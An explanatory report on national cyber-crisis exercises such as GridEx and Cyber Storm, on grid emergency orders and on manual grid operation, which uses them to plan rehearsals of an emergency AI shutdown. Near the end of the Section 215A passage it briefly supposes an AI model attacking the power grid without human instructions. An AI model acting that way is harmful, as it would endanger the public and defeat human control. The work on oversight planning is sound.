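# National cyber-crisis exercises and how they could rehearse an emergency halt of AI systems

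## How large cyber-crisis exercises are built and run

A national cyber-crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which companies and public agencies respond to an invented attack on something a whole country or industry depends on, such as the power grid or the payment system. The best-known series recur every year or two. In North America, the electricity industry runs GridEx, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Cyber Storm. A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia runs Locked Shields, and the American and British financial sectors have Quantum Dawn and SIMEX. Russia goes further by testing on working networks whether its part of the internet can run without the rest of the world. These series are the obvious template for rehearsing an emergency AI halt, which is an urgent, coordinated shutdown of specified AI models, or of the data centres that run them, because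 the authorities judge it dangerous to continue.

The exercises address a problem of divided control. When a disruption spreads across a whole infrastructure, private operators hold the equipment, governments hold the legal powers, and neither sees the full situation. Andrew Tilghman, a Military Times journalist, was admitted to the last day of Cyber Guard 2016, a US military and civilian exercise. He described California reservists sitting beside the civilians who run southern California's ports while a simulated attack disabled the ports' hydraulic systems. The reservists passed reports of the malware up the chain of command and received intelligence about its source in return. In a real attack, they would have needed authorisation from the private companies that own the ports' networks to do anything on them. Without a detailed legal agreement, they could only have watched over an employee's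 shoulder and made suggestions. Two months earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also reported that the Pentagon lacked a clear chain of command for a massive cyberattack.

One modest benefit of an exercise is that it introduces people who would have to work together in a real crisis. For many Cyber Storm players, it is the first time they meet, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

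### One inject, from script to report

Planners first decide what they want to test, then write a script to test it. Planning the 2024 edition of Cyber Storm took about 18 months and five meetings, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). At the fourth meeting, four months before play, planners drew up the master scenario events list, a timed script of all the injects and the response each should prompt. An inject is a piece of scripted news, such as an email, call or alarm, that organisers give to players to move the scenario forward. The US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), calls for each entry to include a number, time, means of delivery, simulated sender, intended recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves.

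*Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a guide written for the US research organisation MITRE, includes enough sample paperwork to follow one simple inject, a computer virus, most of the way through. At 14:05 on the first day of the sample log, the red team (the people who play the attacker) emails the players under the exercise leader's name. The email links to a web page about contaminated water. The page contains the EICAR test string, a harmless piece of text that antivirus programs treat as a virus, and somebody downloads it at 14:25.

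The steps that should follow are already written down. The user disconnects the computer from the network and contacts the unit's security representative, who fills in an incident form with the user and sends it to the cyber security team. The team looks for the source before it lets anyone remove the virus, and it warns the other units. Players have two hours to report an ordinary virus, but only 30 minutes if it cuts off part of the network.

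In the sample log, the players do half of this. At 14:48 they reply that the water email contained a virus. The red team notes that this is good, but that nobody has carried out the incident response process. The log records a second download at 15:11. A prompt warning is meant to prevent such downloads, but it is unclear from the log whether it would have prevented this one.

An observer scores all this on a form prepared in advance, which gives the expected response and the page of the manual that requires it. The observer circles three for a complete response, two for a partial one or one for an incomplete one. The episode above would presumably earn a two. The observer also records whether the players logged the event and filled in the incident form.

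The control cell, which some organisers call the white cell, runs the exercise. Its members release the injects and speak for everyone who is absent, so a player who phones a non-participating ministry still gets an answer. They also have some freedom to depart from the script. "It's not a rote script," one Cyber Guard planner told Military Times. If players miss something on which a later event depends, the controllers can release a contingency inject, a spare prompt written for that case. If players act earlier than the planners expected, the doctrine is to note the time and not intervene. Rear Admiral Kevin Lunday, then director of training at US Cyber Command, said he had the opposing force increase the pressure to keep players "at the point of failure", because that is where they learn.

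Kick suggests going further than a spare prompt. If players fail to notice a hostile scan of their network, he would send in a mentor to teach them to read the firewall's records, then run a similar inject later. This is sensible training, but it makes the second score harder to interpret, because that score reflects the mentor's help as well as the team's ability. Judging a country's readiness from an exercise therefore requires knowing how much coaching the players received.

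Under the US doctrine, controllers should also have a plan for pausing, postponing or cancelling the exercise if a real emergency intrudes. When the red team works on an operational network, a rehearsed attack and a real one can look alike. Kick's remedy is to require the red team to say within 30 minutes whether it caused a suspicious event.

The hotwash, a debriefing for everyone who took part, comes straight after play. The red team reveals what it did, and the players compare their actions with what the script expected. In the virus example, the players would learn about 15:11 here. The hotwash feeds into the after-action report, which sets out what the exercise found and what should change. Kick wants that report written within 21 days. National exercises take longer. Cyber Storm IX took place in April 2024, and its report is dated September. CISA drew the report from observers' notes,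 questionnaires, debriefs, the hotwash and a later after-action meeting, and released it under the label CLEAR, which lets anyone share it. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* report on SIMEX 2018, however, leaves out the lessons for individual firms, which are expected to handle them internally.

### Tabletop, distributed and live-fire play

The virus inject could reach players in several ways. In a tabletop exercise, they would sit in a room, hear that a virus had appeared and say what they would do, without operating any systems. CISA (2023) describes the format as a facilitated discussion in an "informal, stress-free environment". In distributed play, many organisations respond from their own workplaces to versions of one shared scenario, so players would get the news by email or phone and have to find the right colleague. In a live-fire exercise, the attack is real but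 the systems are isolated from the outside world. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) describes "Blue Teams" protecting working systems while a red team attacks them in real time.

Kick allows one to two months to plan a tabletop and six to twelve to plan a fully live exercise, plus another two or three to build up to it. The formats also reveal different problems. A tabletop is good for discovering that two agencies each believe they are in charge, but poor for discovering that the emergency phone number is out of date, because nobody dials it. Distributed play can reveal the outdated number, but the damage to equipment is usually imaginary; HSToday notes that Cyber Storm never touches live systems. Live fire puts technicians under real technical pressure, on a network that the organisers have built. Kick warns that such a network can also be artificial, for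 instance if players who have never hosted their own email have to run an email server.

Organisers therefore combine formats. The 2025 GridEx had exercise play on 18 and 19 November and a tabletop on the 20th, according to APPA (2025), the trade association of US public power utilities. Cyber Command held a tabletop on law and policy several months before Cyber Guard 2016, then mostly kept those questions out of the main event, which one official called "a tactical exercise". Success in the main event was therefore not evidence that the legal questions had been answered.

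| Series | Organiser | First held | Interval | Method | Who plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), through its information-sharing centre | 2011 | Two years | Distributed play, then an executive tabletop | Electric utilities, government agencies, other infrastructure sectors |
| Cyber Storm | CISA | 2006 | Nominally two years | Mostly distributed play, fully simulated | Federal and state agencies, companies from many sectors, partner governments |
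| Locked Shields | NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) | 2010 | One year | Live fire | Multinational teams from armed forces, governments and companies |
| Quantum Dawn | SIFMA, a US securities industry association | 2011 | Two years | Simulation of an attack on the financial sector | Banks, asset managers, market utilities, regulators and other agencies |
| SIMEX | Bank of England with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and industry | 2018 or earlier | Nominally two years | Simulation across the financial sector | Financial firms and the UK financial authorities |
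| Russia's disconnection tests | Communications ministry and the regulator Roskomnadzor | 2014; under the present law, 2019 | At least yearly under government rules | Live tests on working networks | Telecoms operators and state agencies |

Some of these exercises have varied in timing or format. GridEx has kept to its schedule since November 2011, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*, and the next one is due in 2027 (APPA, 2026). Locked Shields has run annually since 2010, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish-French team on the podium at Locked Shields* (2026), although the organisers cancelled the 2020 edition because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Cyber Storm's fourth edition was a series of 15 smaller exercises instead of one large one, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm* web page. SIMEX was part of an "ongoing biennial process" in 2018, according to QA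 Financial's *Bank of England conducts resilience test of UK financial sector*, and later editions are dated 2022 and 2024.

The organiser of an exercise series affects who will join and what they will admit. Quantum Dawn began under the Department of Homeland Security, which later asked the industry to take it over because it wanted the sector to own the programme, according to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*. SIMEX has been a joint venture from the start. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) announcement explains that a standing group of authorities and firms develops each edition and considers the findings afterwards. Locked Shields draws on soldiers, officials and company staff, according to a CCDCOE representative cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (2026).

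### Imposed and chosen disruption

An emergency AI halt would need action from much the same kinds of organisations as a cyber crisis. Developers would have to stop serving the models and stop running them internally. The cloud companies that own many of the data centres would have to shut down machines or cut off particular customers. Services that depend on the models, such as a hospital's note-taking software or a bank's fraud checks, would have to switch to an alternative or close. Governments would have to decide that the danger justified the order, find the legal power to give it, and explain it to the public and to other governments. As in a cyber crisis, companies hold the equipment, governments hold the powers, and neither has all the information. CISA points out that cloud providers deliberately build their services so that they cannot look into their customers' workloads. A provider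 ordered to stop one model may therefore not know which of its machines are running it. Injects, a control cell and a hotwash would suit a rehearsal of such a halt well. Some of the companies it would need already have experience of these methods, since Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all took part in Cyber Storm IX.

An AI halt differs from most of these exercises because the authorities choose the disruption. In the exercises, an attacker usually imposes it, and every player wants to restore service. In a halt, the systems are working and customers are content, so the first visible harm comes from the order itself. Players would have good reason to ask who decided on the halt and on what evidence, whether a company must obey before a court has reviewed the order, and who can declare the halt over. Success would also be judged differently, because a utility that finds an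 ingenious way to keep the lights on during GridEx has done well, while a company that does the same for a halted model has defeated the halt. Scoring could be a practical problem too. The observer's form has a space for the document that requires the expected response, and if no such document exists for a halt, observers can record what the players did but have no agreed standard to score it against.

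Two of the series come closer than the rest to rehearsing a chosen disruption. The scenario in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) was an infrastructure failure that would require "a total shut down and restart of the sector". The failure was imposed, but people would have to decide to close and reopen the financial system and agree on the order for doing so. Russia's tests come closest because the state itself orders the cut. However, their purpose is to show that domestic services can keep running through it, whereas a halt would succeed only if the specified systems stopped.

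## GridEx, the power industry's rehearsal of an attack on the grid

GridEx simulates a coordinated attack by a hostile state on the North American power grid. NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage network, runs the exercise through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which passes threat warnings between utilities and governments. For two days, utilities respond to the attack from their own offices and control rooms. On the third day, senior executives and officials discuss problems that control room staff cannot settle, such as which customers should get power back first. US law lets the federal government order grid operators to act in an emergency, and GridEx executives have discussed how such orders would work. This makes GridEx useful for planning an AI halt, which would also depend on private companies obeying an order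 about their own machines.

### Two days of play and a day of talk

The E-ISAC supplies a storyline and a master list of injects, and each utility adapts them to its own network. Fladhammer (2025), in *Controlled chaos*, described how Minnkota, a power cooperative with assets in North Dakota and Minnesota, did this for GridEx VIII. Its planners started in January for the November exercise. They recruited subject specialists as controllers to work out the details of the injects, so that players would face problems at places they knew. More than 100 people played, including about 30 from the local cooperatives that sell Minnkota's power to households.

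This tailoring makes the exercise more useful to each utility but makes the national results harder to interpret. If one utility's planners choose easy injects and another's choose hard ones, nobody can fairly compare their performance, and an industry-wide pass rate would mean very little.

Matt Duncan, a NERC official, told CyberScoop in 2019 that GridEx was "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations", so a utility that gets through the two days without difficulty has probably set itself too easy a test.

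Minnkota also invited outsiders its players would need in a crisis, including the county's emergency managers, a state intelligence centre, the regional grid operator MISO and Grand Forks Air Force Base. In earlier exercises, according to co-organiser Theresa Allard, players might say they would call the county's emergency managers, but nobody actually called. In 2025 they made the call, and the county's staff were there to respond. This is an improvement, but because the staff were on site, it was a weak test of whether a call would reach them in a real emergency.

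Afterwards, Minnkota's planners had a survey to analyse and more than 80 handwritten cards on which players had noted things to improve. Allard said many of these were achievable, citing documentation, coordination and clearer criteria. Fladhammer reports no dramatic technical discovery, and much of the benefit of distributed play may come from modest improvements like these.

The executive tabletop is by invitation only and deals with strategy and policy. It needs executives because a control-room operator who disconnects a substation has no authority to decide who will compensate the customers. The discussion is only useful if the executives act on it later. After GridEx VII in 2023, they met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the E-ISAC's recommendations, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. Some companies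 had already begun to carry them out, and the E-ISAC was preparing an action plan for its industry and government partners.

### Who takes part

Participation grew from about 75 organisations in 2011 to more than 500 in 2019, by NERC's count. It then fell below 300 in 2021 and to about 250 in 2023. The pandemic is an obvious explanation for the drop in 2021, but a less convincing one for the further drop in 2023.

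The work involved is probably part of the explanation for 2023. Minnkota's planners spent most of a year on GridEx VIII, and a small municipal utility may have nobody to spare for that. The number of individual players in 2023 was high, at roughly 15,000, which suggests that large organisations brought big teams while smaller ones stayed away. The recommendations from GridEx VII included making the exercise more accessible to a diverse range of participants, according to APPA, and involving more Canadian partners.

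The E-ISAC responded with two smaller versions for GridEx VIII, which *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes for other utilities. GridEx-in-a-Box contains shortened master scenario events lists for two brief scenarios, one about physical security and the other about cyber security. A small planning team can pick only the injects that suit its systems. The other version is a tabletop exercise consisting of a slide deck with notes for the discussion leader. It lets a utility talk through roles and decisions without staging anything in real time.

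Utilities also have a regulatory reason to use these kits. One of NERC's security standards requires a test of the incident response plan at least every 15 calendar months, and another requires a test every 36 months. GridEx takes place about every 24 months, so it cannot satisfy the 15-month rule by itself. Graham says utilities can use the kits to meet the testing requirements or to supplement their own exercises in the years between.

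In 2025 participation rose by 48%, to more than 370 organisations. SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) reports 378 organisations and more than 28,000 people. SkySafe sells drone detection and has an interest in the exercise's findings, but its count of organisations fits the other accounts. Its figures average about 74 people per organisation, which is plausible given that Minnkota and its members fielded over 100.

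Accounts differ on how much of the growth came from small and medium-sized utilities. In a statement quoted by APPA, the E-ISAC's chief executive, Michael Ball, said participation by these utilities had risen 70%. Utility Dive (2025) reported him as saying that they made up about 70% of the increase in organisations. Both could be true. The total rose by about 120 organisations, and 70% of that is 84, which would also be a 70% increase if about 120 of these utilities had taken part in 2023.

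Either way, the kits seem to have helped bring in organisations that the full exercise had excluded. But the headline number calls for some care, because an organisation that spent an afternoon on the slide deck presumably counts the same as one that played for two full days.

### GridEx VIII

NERC released its report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026. Press coverage and participants' accounts describe most of the scenario. Fladhammer reported that a fictional country called Crimsonia released two pieces of malware, Icy Gunk and Group Think, while it spread misinformation and coordinated physical threats. The plot involved a forthcoming North American World Cup, and the exercise took place about seven months before the real one. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also lists military threats in the scenario.

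Minnkota's players had to deal with several attacks at once while communications faltered and equipment alarms sounded. Some of the fictional attackers had chainsaws, which people had already used to attack real power infrastructure.

In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard at a nuclear power station, according to Utility Dive, which covered NERC's report in March 2026. A switchyard connects a power station to the transmission network, so damage there can cut off the station's output even if the reactor is unharmed. SkySafe says the drone activity contributed to load shedding, which is deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid stable. It also lists telecommunications failures among the overlapping disruptions.

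The drones exposed a legal problem for utilities, which can watch a drone approach a transformer but are reluctant to stop it because they might be penalised. The Federal Aviation Administration treats drones like any other aircraft and allows very few exceptions to its rules against interfering with them. NERC's spokeswoman, Kimberly Mielcarek, told Utility Dive that utilities have to wait until a drone has landed before they can deal with it, and that by then it is often too late. Players also complained that agencies gave them different guidance on what they could lawfully use to detect drones.

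The players lacked permission rather than skill, which more practice could not have solved, so NERC addressed its main recommendation on drones to governments. It asked the US and Canadian federal authorities to work with industry to identify technology that utilities may legally use, and to clarify what help utilities can expect. It also called for clearer official guidance on drones and how to detect them.

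In December 2025, between the exercise and the report, a defence act gave state and local police a framework for detecting and stopping credible drone threats, according to Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security company. He expected this to make it more practical for utilities and local authorities to coordinate. The electricity industry still wants companies to be able to intercept drones that enter their own airspace, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Utility Dive that it was pursuing such a change.

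An AI halt could run into the same difficulty. A cloud company might see that a customer's model was behaving dangerously and be technically able to stop it, but be unsure whether its contracts or the law allowed it to act. A rehearsal that assumed the company had permission would not test how it handled that uncertainty.

NERC's report also sets out improvements for GridEx IX in 2027, according to APPA. Minnkota planned only a short break before preparing for that exercise.

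### Whose power comes back first

The executives' recommendations after GridEx VII covered ways to keep voice and data communications working and to improve coordination between the federal governments and industry in a large crisis. One of the hardest things to coordinate is the order in which customers get their power back, because the government's priorities can conflict with utilities' restoration plans.

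After a total blackout, a utility cannot simply turn everything on again, because most large power stations need outside electricity to start their pumps, fans and controls. Engineers begin with a few generators that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric plants or small gas turbines. They send power from these along a chosen line to a larger station, connecting some customers along the way because the generators need steady demand to remain stable. Once the larger station is running, they use it to start others. Later, they synchronise the separate islands of working grid and then join them.

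The government may want power restored in a different order. Suppose an air force base is directing the response to the attack and officials want it reconnected immediately, but it is on a line that leads away from the large power station. If engineers supply the base first, they may not have enough power left to start the station, and the whole region, including the base, could wait longer for a dependable supply. If they follow their own plan, the base may be running on emergency generators when the country most needs it.

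Both sides have good reasons in this example, but the utility may not know why the base is so important, perhaps because the reason is secret, and officials may not realise that one early connection could delay thousands of others. They can address this by comparing priorities in advance, finding out which ones the network can physically support, and agreeing who will decide if priorities still conflict. A list of important customers is not enough, because it does not show what the engineers would have to give up to serve them.

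In an AI halt, officials would have to decide whether a hospital or an emergency service could keep using a model after others had lost access, and later which services could restart first. Cloud companies might group their customers by machine or region rather than by how important they are to society. Exempting a single hospital could therefore require a company to keep a whole group of machines running.

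### Running the grid without a market

GridEx VII also led the executives to recommend better operating arrangements for a prolonged disruption of energy markets. In much of the United States, a regional operator such as MISO runs auctions to decide which power stations will produce electricity. Generators offer power at certain prices, and the operator's software selects the cheapest combination that the transmission lines can safely carry. The software also calculates a price for each location, which determines what generators earn and buyers owe.

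An attack could make the bids, measurements or software untrustworthy, and the operator might then have to suspend the electricity market. Supply would still have to match demand from moment to moment. The operator could telephone power stations and tell them how much to produce, which might work well enough for an afternoon. A suspension lasting weeks would be much harder to manage, because the stations would have to keep buying fuel and paying staff without knowing what they would earn.

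In a hypothetical case, a gas-fired station produces 500 megawatts around the clock. Its fuel costs $80 per megawatt-hour, but the last valid market price was $50. If the operator keeps paying that price, the station loses $30 on each of the 12,000 megawatt-hours it produces in a day, which adds up to $360,000 a day, or $10.8 million over 30 days. The owner might have to stop buying gas even if it wanted to help. If the last price were $500 instead, the station would make a large profit and its customers would pay for it.

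A long suspension therefore needs agreed substitute rules for payment and for dispatch, which is the choice of which stations run and at what output. The rules have to cover how the operator will choose among stations without ordinary bids, what price it will pay, and how a generator can recover costs above that price. They also have to cover who can reopen the market and how bills from the suspension will be settled. Australia's market operator had some of these rules ready when it suspended the national spot market for nine days in June 2022. It used a schedule of prices calculated beforehand from recent averages, and generators could claim compensation.

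An AI halt would also cost companies money. A cloud company might lose revenue from idle machines while still paying for the buildings and much of the power, and its customers might demand refunds or sue over interrupted services. If nobody has settled who bears these losses, each company has a reason to delay the halt until its lawyers are satisfied.

### Grid security emergency orders

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the US government order grid operators to act. The president must first identify a grid security emergency in a written directive or determination. The secretary of energy may then order the emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The secretary can do this "with or without notice, hearing, or report".

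The law defines the emergency fairly narrowly. The event must be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm caused by the sun, or a direct physical attack, and it must seriously affect the reliability of critical electric infrastructure or of the electric infrastructure that serves critical defence facilities. The definition includes imminent danger, so the president does not have to wait for damage.

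An order can apply to NERC, to its regional bodies, or to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure in the United States. It lasts at most 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but each time the president must make a new written determination that the emergency continues or that the measures are still needed. The president must also promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress.

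The law also does not treat a company as violating NERC's reliability standards if obeying an order makes it break one. If obeying is expensive and the company cannot recover its prudent costs through its normal rates or market prices, the federal energy regulator must set up a way for it to do so.

Executives discussed these orders in GridEx IV in 2017 and GridEx V in 2019. The main lesson was that officials and operators should work out the likely orders together before an emergency. The law requires the secretary to consult the industry before issuing an order, but only as far as the urgency allows, and a fast-moving attack might leave very little time for that. An order written without the operators could be impossible to carry out or could make a blackout worse. For example, an order to keep a city supplied might overload the only line still serving it.

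An operator usually needs no order to protect its own equipment. An order is more useful when the safest action for the wider grid would be costly or unpopular for the company that has to take it, such as blacking out its own customers to prevent a collapse in a neighbouring region. The order then gives the company legal cover and makes clear who took the decision.

This emergency power is a useful precedent for an AI halt, but it has had only a limited test. No president had declared a grid security emergency by the end of 2024, and the GridEx discussions were tabletop exercises. Participants could find disagreements about who should be consulted or what an order should say, but they could not establish how long a real order would take to get from the White House to a control room, or whether the operator on duty would recognise it as genuine. The American grid is also closely connected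 to Canada's. Under this law, the secretary should consult Canadian authorities where practicable but cannot give orders to Canadian operators.

Section 215A would not authorise a general AI halt. A large data centre might count as a user of critical electric infrastructure, so the secretary could perhaps order it to use less power to protect the grid during an attack. The secretary could not shut it down merely because a model running there was dangerous in some other way. The section might not cover even an AI system that was attacking the grid, because the cyber part of the definition requires a "malicious act" and lawyers could dispute whether a model acting without human instructions had committed one.

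## Running the power grid without control-system data

The long market suspension in GridEx VII's executive scenario began when attackers compromised the software that control centres use to exchange live measurements. Operators lost that data and had to run the grid manually. Control-system data are the measurements and switch positions that let operators monitor and control physical equipment from a control room. Without them, operators can't tell whether the power lines are working properly, even when they are.

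### What operators normally see

A utility watches its own network through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Devices at substations report voltages, power flows and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. Operators can also send commands back, for instance to open a breaker. Most SCADA systems collect readings every two to six seconds, according to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021).

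A utility's SCADA system covers only its own equipment, but trouble on a neighbour's line can spread within minutes. Control centres therefore exchange selected readings over hundreds of data links that use the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP). Regional operators such as MISO rely on these links to monitor a network that many companies own.

Operators use software called the energy management system (EMS) to interpret the readings. Its state estimator compares them with a mathematical model of the network and finds the voltages that fit them best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. If one meter shows 300 megawatts entering a substation and several others show 340 leaving it, the program can usually identify the faulty reading. A contingency analysis program then calculates what would happen if each important line or generator failed. If it finds that losing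 one line would overload another, operators can reduce the flow beforehand. The EMS also adjusts the output of some power stations automatically to keep supply and demand equal.

### What stops when the data stop

A utility that loses only its ICCP links can still see and control its own equipment. The federal energy regulator studied eight utilities and concluded that they did not need ICCP to restore power after a blackout, because the transmission operators who do that work use SCADA (FERC, 2017). A regional operator would be much worse off, because it gets much of its data about the network from other companies.

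Losing SCADA is more serious for a utility than losing the EMS. The screens may stay on, but they no longer show current readings or accept commands. Staff have to travel to each important substation, read the meters, phone in the figures and operate the switches by hand. The state estimator and contingency analysis also stop, because SCADA supplies their input. If only the EMS fails, operators can still see individual lines but lose automatic balancing and warnings about what might overload next.

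None of these losses would black out the grid at once. When a generator fails, the spinning mass of the others releases energy within seconds. Their governors, which work like a car's cruise control, then raise output without outside instructions. These responses stop the fall in frequency, but returning it to normal usually takes central control, which acts within one to ten minutes and needs data.

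Utilities have backups. NATF's *Bulk Electric System Monitoring and Control* (2016), from an association of transmission companies, describes backup control centres that can take over within two hours, with duplicate computers at both sites. This arrangement protects well against a fire or a failed server, but much less well against attackers who have compromised software that both sites run.

Ordinary faults can also make the backups fail. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by a large regional grid operator, describes several incidents in which control centres lost the ability to monitor the grid. In one, maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall, and data remained blocked even though the encrypted link between the centres was working. In another, a failed link left two communication servers each acting as the main one. Their databases no longer matched,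 and the energy management system (EMS) needed a cold restart.

Such failures are rare. *Situational Awareness*, from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, puts these systems' uptime at 99.99%, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year. This reliability benefits the public, but it leaves operators with very little experience of working without the systems.

### The GridEx VII scenario

In November 2023, the executives discussed a far wider and longer failure. It began when the ICCP software was compromised and control centres could no longer rely on one another's data. Operators turned to manual methods. They also suspended the markets, because the market software could not work without data on power flows. Telemetry, the automatic flow of measurements from distant equipment, took a month to be mostly restored.

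The decisions change as a failure like this goes on. Early on, engineers have to decide when to stop trusting a link that still appears to work. Later, executives have to keep generators running without a market. Towards the end, somebody has to decide whether the repaired software is safe to reconnect. Reconnecting too soon could let the attackers back in, but waiting prolongs the manual work.

Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, reports in its blog post *3 Lessons Learned from the Liberty Eclipse Exercise and GridEx VII* that utilities also faced a shorter loss of data in the distributed play. Ransomware disabled market systems and an ICCP link failed. Later, a bomb at a telecommunications building cut off voice and data at the control centre of a reliability coordinator, an operator that oversees the grid across a wide area. Play then jumped forward a week,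 so control-room staff practised only a short disruption. Executives discussed a long one, but nobody practised running the grid by hand for a month.

The executives recommended that the industry define the minimum data needed for basic operation. Balancing supply and demand best illustrates what that data would need to include.

### Balancing by telephone

The North American grid is divided into areas, each with an organisation responsible for balancing it. The main guide is a number called area control error, which shows whether the area is generating too much or too little:

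Area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Exports and the result are in megawatts, and frequency is in hertz. B is the area's frequency bias, which sets how much extra power the area should contribute when frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. By convention B is negative, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. This example leaves out small corrections that NERC includes, such as one for inaccurate meters.

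Suppose that an area has agreed to export 200 megawatts and is actually exporting 260. Its bias is −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of the scheduled 60:

Area control error = (260 − 200) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60.00) = 60 − 10 = 50 megawatts

The area is sending out 60 megawatts more than it agreed to. Because frequency is slightly low, 10 of those are its share of the help that every area owes the others. The remaining 50 are excess generation. A sudden loss of data-centre demand would also increase the excess. Correcting it is not very urgent, because it is helping to raise the frequency, but an operator who wants to return to schedule would cut output by 50 megawatts.

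Now suppose that somebody telephoned in the export reading and it is 15 minutes old. The EMS would have recalculated the error at least 150 times in that interval, since NERC describes a calculation at least every six seconds. The frequency reading is still current, because frequency is practically the same across the whole interconnected grid and the control room can measure it locally. But demand in the area has risen by 90 megawatts while generation has stayed the same, so the true export is now 170:

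Area control error = (170 − 200) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60.00) = −30 − 10 = −40 megawatts

The area is 40 megawatts short. If the operator trusts the old reading and cuts output by 50 megawatts, the shortfall grows to 90. The mistake would barely show in the grid's frequency, because generators across the interconnected grid share the shortfall.

A bias of this size would suit an area with a peak demand of around 5,000 megawatts, where a rise of 90 megawatts in 15 minutes is ordinary. If the area were in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the continent east of the Rockies, NERC's formula would permit a shortfall of about 73 megawatts at 59.98 hertz. The operator's mistaken correction has therefore taken the area from inside the limit to outside it. The area may stay outside for no more than 30 minutes, and waiting for another reading that arrives 15 minutes late would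 use up half of that time.

It would help if callers gave the time of each reading and if operators compared two readings before acting, made only part of the correction and agreed with neighbours to keep exports constant for several hours. An area could also ignore exports and balance supply and demand using frequency alone. Texas and Quebec already do something close to this, because each is a separate grid with a single balancing organisation. It would be riskier in the Eastern Interconnection, where many areas share one frequency, because frequency could look normal while large unplanned flows built up on the lines between areas.

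### A minimal set of data

To balance the grid, operators need fairly little data: the frequency, the flow on each line to a neighbouring grid, the agreed exports and the time of each reading. To protect the lines as well, they would need voltages, flows and breaker positions at the most important substations, and the output and spare capacity of the main generators.

NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) addressed a question from industry leaders about how utilities would cope if they lost both their main and backup control systems across several regions for several days. A limited survey ranked eleven capabilities by priority. Voice communication with other organisations came first, followed by internal voice communication, the calculation of area control error, and frequency readings. Monitoring and control of the transmission system came fifth,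 while state estimation and contingency analysis came only eighth.

This order makes sense for the first few hours, when a serious imbalance is the most urgent danger. It seems riskier over a month, because lines and generators will fail in that time for ordinary reasons, and without contingency analysis operators may not know which failures would overload other equipment. They would probably have to send less power over long distances to leave a wider margin for error, which could mean running more expensive power stations or cutting off some customers.

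Usable data also has to specify meters, units and signs. Most areas count power flowing out as positive, so a caller who reverses the sign reports an export as an import. FERC notes that substation meters generally show amperes while control centres work in megawatts, and converting between them requires the line's voltage. A current of 400 amperes carries about 239 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) on a 345-kilovolt line, but only about 96 on a 138-kilovolt line, so an operator who confused the two voltages would be off by more than a factor of two.

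Several of the utilities in FERC's study had built or were working on parts of such a system. Some had backup programs that calculate area control error from separate data links. FERC also suggested letting key substation devices switch to a mobile network, and building a small third EMS that would need only a limited number of readings.

During an AI halt, officials might not be able to inspect every machine, but they would need to know at least which sites held the specified models, whether each site had stopped them and when someone last checked. The time of the check matters here too, because a site could restart the models within minutes of confirming a stop.

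### Two real failures and a test grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Shortly after 2 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without the operators noticing. Over the next hour and a half, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring operators and power stations phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarms and were slow to believe the callers. MISO, the regional grid coordinator, could not give them a reliable warning. Its state estimator, the software that calculates grid conditions from measurements, was missing the status of a line and did not produce usable results for most of the afternoon. Failures began cascading across the region soon after 4 p.m.

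Much of FirstEnergy's data was still arriving that afternoon. Its operators could have phoned substations and shed load if they had known their picture of the grid was out of date. A tabletop exercise tends to skip the step of discovering this, because the discussion leader announces that the data are unreliable and the players can go straight to the manual plan.

Ukraine provides better evidence that manual work can succeed. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity distributors, opened breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment the distributors needed for remote control. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The distributors then worked with limited remote control for months.

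This recovery was impressive, but the task was much easier than the one in GridEx VII. The distributors only had to reconnect local networks to a national grid that was still running and that someone else was balancing. Their crews were also used to operating switches by hand. A utility that has automated its substations and cut its field staff might take much longer.

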